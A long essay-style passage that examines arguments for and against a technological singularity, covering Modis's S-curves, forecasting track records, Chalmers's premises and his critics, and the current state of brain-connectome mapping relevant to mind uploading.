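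Modis (2011) argues in *There Will Be No Singularity* that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve, and that the "knee", where growth starts to look explosive, comes no later than about 13 per cent of the way to the ceiling. The standard S-curve is *x* = *M*/(1 + e^(−*kt*)), where *M* is the ceiling and *t* is measured from the midpoint. Early on, it nearly matches the exponential *M*e^(*kt*), and the ratio of the S-curve to the exponential is 1 − *x*/*M*. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the S-curve is therefore already 13 per cent below the exponential, and *x* can grow only about eightfold more. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis likewise allows about one order of magnitude of further growth after Kurzweil's knee.

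Modis's algebra is correct, but it helps only if the knee is where he thinks it is. A pure exponential has no knee, and early data fit any curve with a high enough ceiling. The amount of computing a dollar buys has grown by far more than a factor of ten since *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, so the supposed knee was not a real one, at least for computing. Modis could answer that he means the complexity of the world as a whole, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

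Modis makes a better objection in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, his update of the milestone study. He argues that the exponential implied three new "cosmic" milestones, on a par with the great events of the past, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

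This test at least has dates, but someone has to decide which events count as milestones, and it usually takes decades to tell. A historian in 2100 might well include the smartphone or the neural networks of the 2010s. If AI turns out to have changed everything by 2030, Kurzweil can say that he was right and Modis that his milestone came a little early.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil knows every apparent exponential is really an S-curve or some other curve that eventually bends. Kurzweil counts on a new technology to take over each time, as happened in computing when relays gave way to vacuum tubes, then transistors, then chips. But each transition required an invention, and past inventions don't guarantee the next one.

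The curves also can't give a date for a singularity. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that a mathematical singularity requires a growth rate that goes to infinity, which an exponential's never does. Kurzweil sometimes describes growth that is faster than exponential. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, takes literally Kurzweil's claim that a century's worth of progress would take fourteen years from 2000, then seven, and so on. If the interval keeps halving, the sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … is 28, so infinitely many centuries' worth of progress would be over by 2028.

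Kurzweil set the singularity at 2045 because he expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He chose the threshold of a billion himself, and a threshold of a million would have given an earlier year on the same curve.

### Whether the new definition can fail

In 2026, Clark used a loose definition under which the singularity has begun once people struggle to keep up with science that AI has sped up. It is hard to say what would have shown him wrong, since people have complained about keeping up with science for generations.

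In a parallel from the history of prophecy, *The Truth of Messages from Beyond* (2026), an article on the oracles in Herodotus, argues that events can refute only a particular interpretation of a prophecy, never the prophecy itself. The article also mentions modern believers, and Laughead fits the description. After the saucers failed to come, he suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". The philosopher Karl Popper remarked in 1945, in a passage the blogger Perone quotes, that prophets run little risk of exposure because they can always make "less sweeping predictions".

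Kurzweil has benefited from loosely worded predictions before. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* argues that most of his predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". For example, he predicted that computers would disappear by 2010, which was a weak prediction if he only meant that they would get smaller and more common. Kurzweil gave his own predictions for 2009 a score of 86 per cent. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) used the book those predictions came from as a case study in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and their volunteer graders rated fewer than half of its predictions true.

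Still, Laughead reinterpreted his prophecy after it had failed, whereas Clark and the others announced the singularity in 2026, before Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates had come and in a year of real advances. They look more like people celebrating early than people consoling themselves over a failed prediction.

The older forecasts can also still be tested, as long as people don't let the forecasters change their definitions afterward. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they wrote detailed rules for how judges would question the machine and the human competitors. If the machine loses, Kurzweil can't use Clark's definition to claim the money.

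### The sceptics' record

Sceptics have an advantage in AI forecasting. Someone who says every year that human-level AI won't arrive in the next twelve months has been right for seventy years without knowing anything about computers. Testing whether sceptics have any skill requires predictions that could have gone either way.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked for the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave 2.3 per cent and the subject experts 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached the gold-medal standard.

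A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25. The superforecasters and the experts both doubted an event that then happened, and they score 0.95 and 0.84. Good said only that his machine was more probable than not by 2000. If he meant 60 per cent, his failed prediction scores 0.36. One question each is far too few to rank anybody, but forecasters can score as badly by confidently ruling out an advance as by confidently expecting one.

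The error hasn't always been in that direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded an earlier survey in which AI researchers had dated a list of milestones. They expected AI to transcribe speech as well as a person by 2026, and the article judged that it did so in 2022. But they also expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a person by 2022, and it still could not when the article graded the survey. More recently, in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from new benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's date of 2050 for AGI is too late, but it doesn't show that it is, because benchmarks test a narrower range of abilities than AGI would need.

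Rodney Brooks, who passed on the story of Maes's talk, is a sceptic who publicly tracks his own predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of technologies with dates in the form "no earlier than" or "by", and he has added comments as the dates come up. In *Predictions Scorecard*, he also marks some items "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. This is a bold claim, because a single success before then would prove him wrong.

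Sceptics of the singularity can also make predictions that fail, as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter did. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might get bored of chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. Hofstadter still doubted the claims of Kurzweil and Moravec, which he helped to put up for debate at Stanford in 2000, and thought that machines to rival the human mind were very far away.

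In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that systems like ChatGPT had overturned his earlier view, that the experience was traumatic, and that AI might soon leave people far behind. He had defended the opposite view in decades of published work and gained nothing obvious by giving it up. If Festinger's account were a general rule, Hofstadter should have explained away the evidence and tried to win others over to his old view. His change of mind isn't strong evidence that the singularity is close, since experts who change their minds get no more feedback about the future than those who don't.

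## Philosophical arguments that the belief outruns its reasons

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) rewrote Good's reasoning with explicit premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version doesn't depend on Kurzweil's curves or on any predicted date, so a missed deadline does little to refute it. A critic who thinks that belief in the singularity goes further than the reasons for it therefore has to answer Chalmers's argument first.

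### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument is:

1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
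4. So superintelligence will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to every line of his argument. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument. In a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he complained that Chalmers wouldn't define the three kinds of AI, and he took a defeater to be anything that might get in the way. Chalmers's paper, however, contains the definitions above and limits defeaters to things that keep an existing ability from being used. If machines turn out to lack the ability to build better machines, the argument is wrong, but that lack isn't a defeater in the paper's sense.

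Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, and a good emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which lets him set aside the doubts of philosophers such as John Searle about whether a computer could really understand anything.

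Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, anyone who wonders how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did, so they can infer little from their own existence. Chalmers largely accepted this in his 2012 reply to commentators and gave the argument from evolution a secondary role.

The second premise requires an extendible method, a way of building AI that people can easily improve to get something more intelligent. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Brain emulation isn't extendible either, because a more accurate emulation is only more like the original brain. This is a problem for Chalmers, whose main support for the first premise is brain emulation. He answers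 that emulated researchers on fast computers could help find an extendible method.

The problem matters less now than it did in 2010, because today's strongest systems come from machine learning. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, since people could improve the learning algorithm and train systems for longer. Companies have since done both many times, though so far with systems that fall short of AI in his sense.

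The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. To fit within thirty years, each generation would have about seven months. But if the gains halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, the machines would never get more than about 21 per cent beyond where they started.

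Chalmers defends the thesis by pointing out that Alan Turing's ability was not very far above the average person's, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is suggestive, but Turing built on other people's work, and a comparison of two people is weak evidence about machines far beyond both. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his proof defines each step as having at least a fixed size. That answers the formal objection, but it doesn't show that real machines will keep managing steps of that size, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument here. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has since made diminishing returns a large part of his case against the singularity.

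Chalmers shows that the argument for a singularity does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, which weakens the common objection, made by Riemer and Peter among others, that no such quantity exists. The argument needs only an ability that helps to increase itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as scientific reasoning. But that link is an additional premise and could fail, since a machine that became vastly better at programming might be no better at making peace.

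Chalmers also published a parody of Good's argument, which a teacher suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" would be better than every existing teacher at all kinds of teaching, including training teachers. It could therefore train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects this to happen, although the reasoning has the same form as Good's. The difference has to come from facts about the two cases. Pupils' brains limit what even the best teacher can do, while designers can change the machine itself. Anyone who accepts Good's argument is relying on such facts and needs evidence for them.

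### Prinz's reply

The philosopher Jesse Prinz answered Chalmers in "Singularity and Inevitable Doom" (2012). He pointed out that if AI is centuries away and each later step takes decades, superintelligence will arrive after everyone living today is dead, unless people find a way to extend life dramatically.

Prinz then argued that a defeater was predictable. He started from Bostrom's simulation argument, roughly that advanced civilizations might run so many simulations of worlds like ours that most people who ever exist would be simulated. Prinz reasoned that if a singularity is likely, it has probably already happened and we are living in a simulation that superintelligent beings created. Those beings would probably destroy us before we built a superintelligence that could threaten them.

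Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the simulation argument but thought that Prinz had misapplied it. He argued that superintelligent beings would probably run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics at the end, much as scientists leave a program running overnight. If they also took precautions against leaks, an unwatched simulation would not endanger them. This seems a reasonable answer, though neither philosopher has evidence about how superintelligent beings would run simulations.

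Prinz also mentioned more ordinary ways humanity could destroy itself before a singularity, including disease, weapons and environmental damage. Chalmers replied that this might happen, and was content to conclude that there will be a singularity unless defeaters prevent it.

This concession matters more than the dispute about simulations. Someone who is 80 per cent confident that the three premises are all true, and who thinks there is an even chance of a defeater, should put the chance of superintelligence at about 40 per cent. Chalmers's argument concerns the first number and provides almost no basis for estimating the second, although he considered unwillingness to build such machines the most likely obstacle. His own forecast in 2010 was also cautious. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhere over one half.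 People who cite him to support a confident forecast for the next few years are claiming much more than he did.

### The charge of fideism

Fideism means holding a belief on faith, without sufficient reasons or against them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers took the word from theology in the late nineteenth century, when it referred to a Catholic movement that emphasized tradition over reason, and its use is still contested. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, applied it to people who expect a singularity within about a century. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and Alexander Bringsjord published a fuller version with Paul Bello in 2012. Their argument is roughly this:

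1. The singularity is "weighty" and unseen. It would be momentous, and nobody can observe it yet.
2. There are three possible bases for belief in such a thing. Rationalists require a deductive proof or argument, empiricists require direct perception, and fideists believe without evidence or even against it.
3. The deductive arguments for the singularity fail.
4. Nobody has perceived the singularity, and what people do perceive counts against it, because a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language.
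5. So people who believe in the singularity are fideists, and nobody in science or engineering should take the belief seriously.

The fuller paper defends the third step by supposing that human minds can do more than any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In that case, if AI and the process of building it are both limited to what a Turing machine can do, AI will never reach the human level. The supposition isn't contradictory, so Chalmers's first premise isn't certain, but he never said it was. To show that belief in the premise is unreasonable, the paper would have to show that the supposition is likely.

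In a separate commentary, Selmer Bringsjord made the stronger claim that a machine at Turing level can never create anything above that level, so ordinary AI can never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still be a Turing machine. For all anyone knows, mice, apes and Einstein are Turing machines, and there is no reason to think that people are near the upper limit of what such machines can do. If human brains rely on a natural process that no computer can imitate, engineers could presumably build machines that use the same process.

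The second step has a more basic fault, because it leaves out most of the ways people support beliefs about the future. In 1939, the physicists who thought an atomic bomb was possible had neither a proof nor a bomb to observe. But they had measured the neutrons that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, and those measurements made a chain reaction plausible. On a strict reading of the scheme, they were fideists. Bringsjord and Bringsjord do allow moderate and weak forms of rationalism, which require less than a proof, but Chalmers's argument might satisfy one of those. Vinge, who replied to the fuller paper, said pure rationalism isn't much use outside mathematics. He preferred to set out several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

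"Fideist" also seems to be the wrong word for most believers in the singularity. In a LessWrong discussion about Charles Stross, one commenter noted that the paper sets out to debunk arguments for the singularity, and doubted that its authors knew what "fideist" meant. Kierkegaard, their example of a fideist, embraced a belief because it was absurd. Kurzweil publishes charts to support his belief, and if they are misleading, his failing is bad reasoning, not fideism. The charge could still be true of someone who would keep believing in the singularity after every argument for it had failed, but to show this a critic would need to study how believers respond to contrary evidence.

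The fourth step has held up worst. AI systems now carry on long conversations in many languages, which no toddler can do. The fuller paper also proposed that AI researchers try to build a system that could write a program for a simple function given in ordinary mathematical notation. Vinge thought this sounded feasible with the software of 2012, and it is now routine. One part of the comparison with toddlers is still valid, because a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. But anyone who counted the machines' failures against the singularity has to count their successes in its favour. Bringsjord and Bringsjord could insist that only direct perception of the singularity would be evidence for it, but then the machines' failure to match a toddler was never evidence against it.

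The results of 2025 and 2026 support the first of the three premises much more than they support the proportionality thesis. The first premise says only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, and the gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad and the later work on research mathematics make that hard to dismiss as an article of faith. Claude agents also outdid human researchers on a safety problem, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Nobody has yet watched machines design several generations of better machines and measured whether the gains shrink. A person who is certain of the third premise today has some evidence for it, but not enough to justify certainty.

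### The first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticized AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, would not have been impressed by a list of recent successes. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), he credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with identifying the mistake of treating an early success as the first step towards a goal. Calling it a first step assumes that further steps will reach the goal. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates this with a monkey that climbs a tree and gets a little nearer to the moon, but will never get there by climbing trees.

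A new system does something that only people could do before, so it is closer to human intelligence than earlier systems were. The fallacy is to conclude that more work of the same kind will eventually reach human intelligence. That doesn't follow unless the method is capable of reaching it.

Computer chess is a good historical example. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that there were already machines that "think, that learn and that create", and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years. Simon had imagined this victory as a stage on the way to general intelligence, but the methods that made Deep Blue so good at chess led little further.

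Dreyfus argues that an inference is invalid, which doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Some first steps do lead to the goal. In 1949 an American two-stage rocket rose to about 390 kilometres, roughly a thousandth of the distance to the moon. Anyone judging only by the distance left would have seen little difference between the rocket and the monkey. But physicists had a theory that covered the whole route. They knew what speed a spacecraft needed to reach the moon, and that a bigger rocket with more stages could achieve it.

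Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, so evidence that AI is on the right path has to be less direct. A method that succeeds at many unrelated tasks without a redesign for each is less likely to be a dead end than one that only plays chess. Success at tasks that sceptics had said were beyond the method is also evidence, because believers didn't choose those tests. Accurate predictions of how much a given increase in computing power will improve a system would also help, if they held for the tasks that matter as well as the easy ones. The best evidence for Good's loop would be AI systems that speed up AI research, followed by successors that speed it up at least as much again.

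Today's systems do well on the first two. The same general kind of model writes programs, proves theorems and holds conversations. Bringsjord and Bringsjord had named conversation as an obstacle. Dreyfus's diagnosis also applied mainly to a different approach from the one behind today's systems. An essay by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart distinguishes two schools of AI. One treated the mind as a system that manipulates symbols by rules, and the other drew on statistics and tried to imitate the brain. Dreyfus thought that the researchers of the 1960s had doomed their work by following the first school. Present systems descend from the second, so they might succeed even if he was right about that earlier work.

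The evidence is weaker on the remaining points. Bostrom noted that current systems don't keep learning as they work, and it isn't clear whether researchers can fix this by extending present methods or will need a new idea. Chalmers himself warned that, over AI's long history, the pioneers of many methods made optimistic predictions and then ran into trouble. He thought so many disappointments should make everyone less confident, including people who find the next method promising.

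WNYC's *The Ethics Of The 'Singularity'* calls the singularity a fantasy, arguing that nobody has built anything as intelligent as an amoeba. On this view, Siri and Deep Blue display only the intelligence of the people who made them. That may be correct about what intelligence is, but it doesn't answer Chalmers, who judges machines by what they do. If a machine without an amoeba's intelligence can design better machines, the cycle of improvement can still continue.

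### When a possibility becomes a demand

Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science and technology, was concerned with what people infer from the possibility of a singularity more than with whether it would happen. In "If and Then", a 2007 article about the ethics of nanotechnology, he described how speculative writers begin a sentence by saying that something might become possible, then end it with a consequence that needs attention now, as if the possibility were already a fact.

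One of Nordmann's examples concerns immortality. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. But people can easily drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. Nordmann thought that ethicists who argue this way waste limited moral concern on imagined problems when real ones need it. In "Singular Simplicity", published in IEEE Spectrum the following year, he turned to the singularity itself, which he saw as the result of following one idea, exponential growth, to its end.

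The young Yudkowsky closely fits Nordmann's pattern, since he moved from the possibility of a superintelligence to a duty to hasten it. His reasons for thinking it was possible came nowhere near supporting such an urgent duty.

However, people often have to prepare for things that will probably never happen. A homeowner who buys fire insurance weighs its cost against the size and likelihood of the loss, without confusing a possible fire with a real one. Chalmers argued similarly that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it. This would leave thousands to think about the internet and millions to think about the environment.

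Nordmann could reply that Chalmers has assumed the 1 per cent. This is a fair point, because high stakes alone can't justify preparing. Pascal's wager is the classic example of this mistake. If heaven is infinitely valuable, then any chance of it, however small, seems to justify belief in God, and a large enough promise would justify belief in almost anything. The case for preparing therefore needs a probability supported by something other than the stakes, and a preparation that would help. Chalmers offers his three premises as support for the probability, and they seem more than good enough for 1 per cent, even for someone who doubts the proportionality thesis.

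Nordmann's criticism matters more when singularity forecasts are used to justify larger demands. Paying a hundred researchers to study a possibility requires very little confidence in it. A ban on advanced AI or a race to build it would require more, because either would have serious downsides even if superintelligence never came. Nordmann's worry about scarce attention hardly applies to a hundred people, but it becomes serious if governments neglect other problems because they expect AGI to solve them.

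### Floridi on believers and deniers

In a 2016 essay for Aeon, "Should We Be Afraid of AI?", the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi criticized both singularitarians and their opponents, whom he calls "AItheists". He says singularitarians hold three dogmas: that an ultraintelligent machine is likely in the foreseeable future, that it could come to dominate humanity, and that the present generation's main responsibility is to prevent this or make the machine benign. AItheists are just as sure that true AI is impossible. They argue that computers can never think because they are only Turing machines, which only shuffle symbols.

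Floridi compares the dispute to a quarrel between religious believers and atheists that neither side can win. He argues that both sides are so occupied with whether machines will think that they overlook how people are redesigning their homes, cities and workplaces around machines that perform tasks well without any intelligence. He says this redesign deserves far more attention than a hypothetical superintelligence.

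Floridi also attacks the singularitarians' reasoning, much as Nordmann does. We would be in trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, but Floridi remarks that we would be in worse trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse did. A conditional statement can be true even when there is no reason to worry about it.

The comparison with the Horsemen works only if the two events are about equally unlikely. Nobody has proposed a way to produce the Horsemen, whereas Chalmers describes several ways to produce human-level AI, and engineers are spending heavily on one of them. Floridi allows that true AI is logically possible but calls it utterly implausible, which for practical purposes puts him with the deniers rather than midway between the two camps. Someone who thought that neither side had good evidence would give a probability somewhere in the middle.

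Floridi accuses both sides of relying on faith, but Chalmers and Searle do not. Chalmers presents premises and says where they might fail, and Searle argues that a program could follow rules for using words without understanding them. Both may be mistaken, but they could also both be right. If machines can perform every intellectual task without understanding anything, Searle is right about minds and there could still be an explosion in what machines can do. Floridi's observation that machines succeed without intelligence also allows for such an explosion, since Good's loop needs only machines that succeed at designing machines.

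His criticism applies better to the tone of the public argument, in which people on both sides often claim to know things that nobody knows. He is also right that machines well short of superintelligence can transform a society. But this is a reason to study those machines as well, since superintelligence can still be important even if they are more important. Chalmers had already replied to similar advice from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that dependence on the internet was the more pressing subject.

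### Whether the subject deserves academic study

Good was an eminent statistician, but academics paid little attention to his article on ultraintelligent machines. For decades people mostly discussed the idea on internet forums, in popular books and at events organized by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers thought its speculative flavour had put academics off, which he regretted. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012) likewise called derision of the idea misplaced, since the arguments raise serious questions in philosophy and science, and the consequences would be enormous if they were right.

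Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who ran a London think tank called the Sapience Project, describes this dispute from the inside in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016). He found it unusual that so many critics attacked the legitimacy of the debate instead of the arguments in it. Journalists and commentators dismissed concern about AI as cultish or as the "rapture of the nerds", and one American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites".

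Eden and his colleagues organized sessions on the singularity at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010, and concluded that nobody had yet debated the merits of the idea properly. They then tried to supply that debate in a book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, inviting experts with opposing views to contribute essays and known critics to write a short rebuttal to each. The book included the fideism paper and Vinge's reply.

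Eden blames much of the hostility on confusion about what "singularity" means. Some people use the word for superintelligent machines, which might be one of the greatest threats to humanity. Others use it for people who have merged with technology and overcome disease and ageing. Newspapers often mix up these two scenarios, and films add a third, in which malevolent robots rise up against humanity. Eden says critics have attacked these film plots and attributed them to researchers who reject them. The researchers worry that a superintelligent machine might be indifferent to people rather than malevolent.

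Some of Eden's claims are less convincing. He writes that experts largely agree about when human-level AI will arrive, but survey estimates are decades apart and shift with the wording of the question. He also reports that no participant in his conference sessions argued for ignoring the risks of AI. People rarely travel abroad to discuss a subject they think is worthless, so the participants' views are weak evidence of what academics in general think.

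The symposium on Chalmers's paper is better evidence because it included many sceptics. By Chalmers's count, about fifteen of the 26 commentaries supported the idea of a singularity or were sympathetic to it, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. Only three of those seven dealt with his arguments in detail, and the other four did not say which premise they rejected. Chalmers thought the whole argument might depend on the proportionality thesis, but none of the 26 concentrated on this thesis, which is the argument's weakest point.

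When Bringsjord and Bringsjord conclude that belief in the singularity "is not to be taken seriously", they conflate whether the belief is justified with whether the arguments for it deserve careful study. Arguments for an unjustified belief can still deserve such study, and their own paper is an example of it. It would also be a mistake to treat scholarly attention as evidence that the belief is justified. According to a research record at the Australian National University, Chalmers's paper has 427 citations and encouraged philosophers of mind to take the singularity more seriously. That makes the subject respectable, but many of those citations may come from people who think he is wrong.

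## The claim that mind uploading presumes a mastery we lack

Chalmers relied on brain emulation to argue that human-level AI is possible, and for that purpose a model of any healthy human brain would do. Mind uploading demands more, because the model has to be a particular person, with that person's memories and character. Critics object that people who promise uploading take mastery for granted. Mastery here means the knowledge and control that someone needs to bring about a result reliably. Put together from several critics, the argument runs as follows:

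1. To upload a person, scientists have to scan everything in the brain that makes that person who they are.
2. To do that, they have to know which details of the brain matter.
3. They then have to turn the scan into a model that runs correctly.
4. They also need a way to tell whether it worked.
5. Nobody can do any of this for a human brain.
6. So anyone who promises uploading by a particular date is claiming a mastery that nobody has, which is hubris.

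Step 6 doesn't follow from step 5 alone. A dated promise can be reasonable if the people making it can say what is missing and how to get it. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, nobody could sequence a whole human genome, yet its leaders planned to do it in fifteen years and announced after thirteen that they had finished. They knew from the start that they had to read a long sequence of four chemical letters, and they could check any stretch by reading it again. The physicist Richard Jones, writing in The Conversation, names Kurzweil as the person who has done most to popularize the idea that uploading could be possible, perhaps as soon as 2045. The critics' case depends on whether anyone can say what is missing for uploading.

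### Three meanings of hubris

Some people who call mind uploading hubris mean that its forecasters are overconfident about what they know. A forecaster who names a year for uploading without knowing what the scan has to record claims to know more than he does.

Others mean overconfidence about control, the belief that one can make something happen when one can't. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said of building a human brain that "we can do it in 10 years" (quoted by the science journalist John Horgan in Scientific American's *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the project's 2024 model, which contains 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex, or one for every 20,000 in a human brain. Markram knew a great deal about neurons, and his mistake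 was mostly about what a team could build with that knowledge.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel criticized a third fault, a wrong attitude to human limits. In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), he criticized parents' wish to choose their children's genes as a "drive to mastery" that leaves no room to appreciate human abilities as partly a gift. He thought people who lost this appreciation would become less humble, be held responsible for traits that used to be a matter of luck, and feel less solidarity with unlucky people.

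Uploading looks like an extreme case of this drive, since the person would give up the whole body to escape its limits. But Sandel worried mainly about parents who impose their wishes on a child, whereas an adult who uploads would be choosing for herself. He also accepted medicine because it restores normal health. Ageing is hard to place under that rule because it is a normal part of life but also leads to many of the diseases that doctors treat.

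*Responses to contrarianism in AI*, a web page that reprints part of *The Singularity Is Near*, quotes Kurzweil in 2020 comparing such debates to "stones in a stream" that the water runs around. He is predicting that ethical objections won't stop a technology, which doesn't show that the objections are wrong. A successful upload would prove that the critics had been wrong about knowledge and control, but Sandel could object to it as strongly as before. Because his objection doesn't depend on whether uploading is possible, it can't be used to judge whether 2045 is a realistic date.

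### How much of a brain anyone has scanned

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. To learn what the neurons do, researchers have to record their activity separately, while the animal is alive. The table, based mostly on figures from Zanichelli and colleagues, shows how far both efforts have progressed.

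| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped down to single connections | Most neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete, in several individuals | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, checking unfinished | More than 70,000, once a second |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million, in the cortex |
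| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | About 100 with a single probe |

Mapping the fly's brain is the largest success so far. In 2024, researchers published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions between neurons. Hundreds of scientists and volunteers spent 33 person-years correcting it. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* has since announced a map of the male brain.

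The mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The sample of mouse cortex that a large consortium described in 2025 contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A human sample described in 2024 came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in it, but people had fully checked only 104 of the neurons when the data was released.

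The human sample, roughly one cubic millimetre, produced about 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of images. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so at the same rate its images would fill about 1.7 zettabytes (1.7 million petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, assuming a resolution of 10 nanometres in every direction and two bytes for each point. Software can already compress such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce 1.7 zettabytes to about 13,000 petabytes.

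Storing the data is probably easier than scanning the brain and correcting the reconstruction. At current speeds, scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the reconstruction of each neuron in the human sample. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

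These figures are falling quickly, however. Reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm map and about $100 in recent zebrafish work. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that mapping the whole brain would cost about $100 million over five years. It attributes the drop to a gel that swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that does most of the proofreading.

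If the new estimate is right, mapping a human brain would cost $120 billion when scaled by number of neurons, or $240 billion when scaled by volume. A rich country could afford that. But nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain at the lower price, and the person who made the estimate had spent a year writing a 175-page report on how to emulate brains.

Critics should be careful about relying on scale alone. In his 2015 blog post *Reconstructing a brain*, the biologist PZ Myers used a new reconstruction of mouse cortex to argue against Kurzweil's admirers. The sample measured 1,500 cubic micrometres. The cubic-millimetre samples that followed within ten years are about 670,000 times larger, and a human brain is about 1.2 million times larger again. The comparison overstates the progress, because only the 2015 sample was traced completely. Even so, another increase of similar size no longer seems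 absurd.

Myers also pointed out that the chemical used to fix the tissue preserves the shape of every neuron but destroys much of the information about its molecules, and more microscopes won't recover that information. Whether this loss would ruin an upload depends on which molecules matter.

### Which details matter

The roundworm is the best test of this claim, because researchers published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a model that reproduces the worm's full range of behavior. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can simulate basic crawling, but its worm can't yet follow a smell, seek a comfortable temperature or learn. A newer Chinese model moves in a realistic zigzag.

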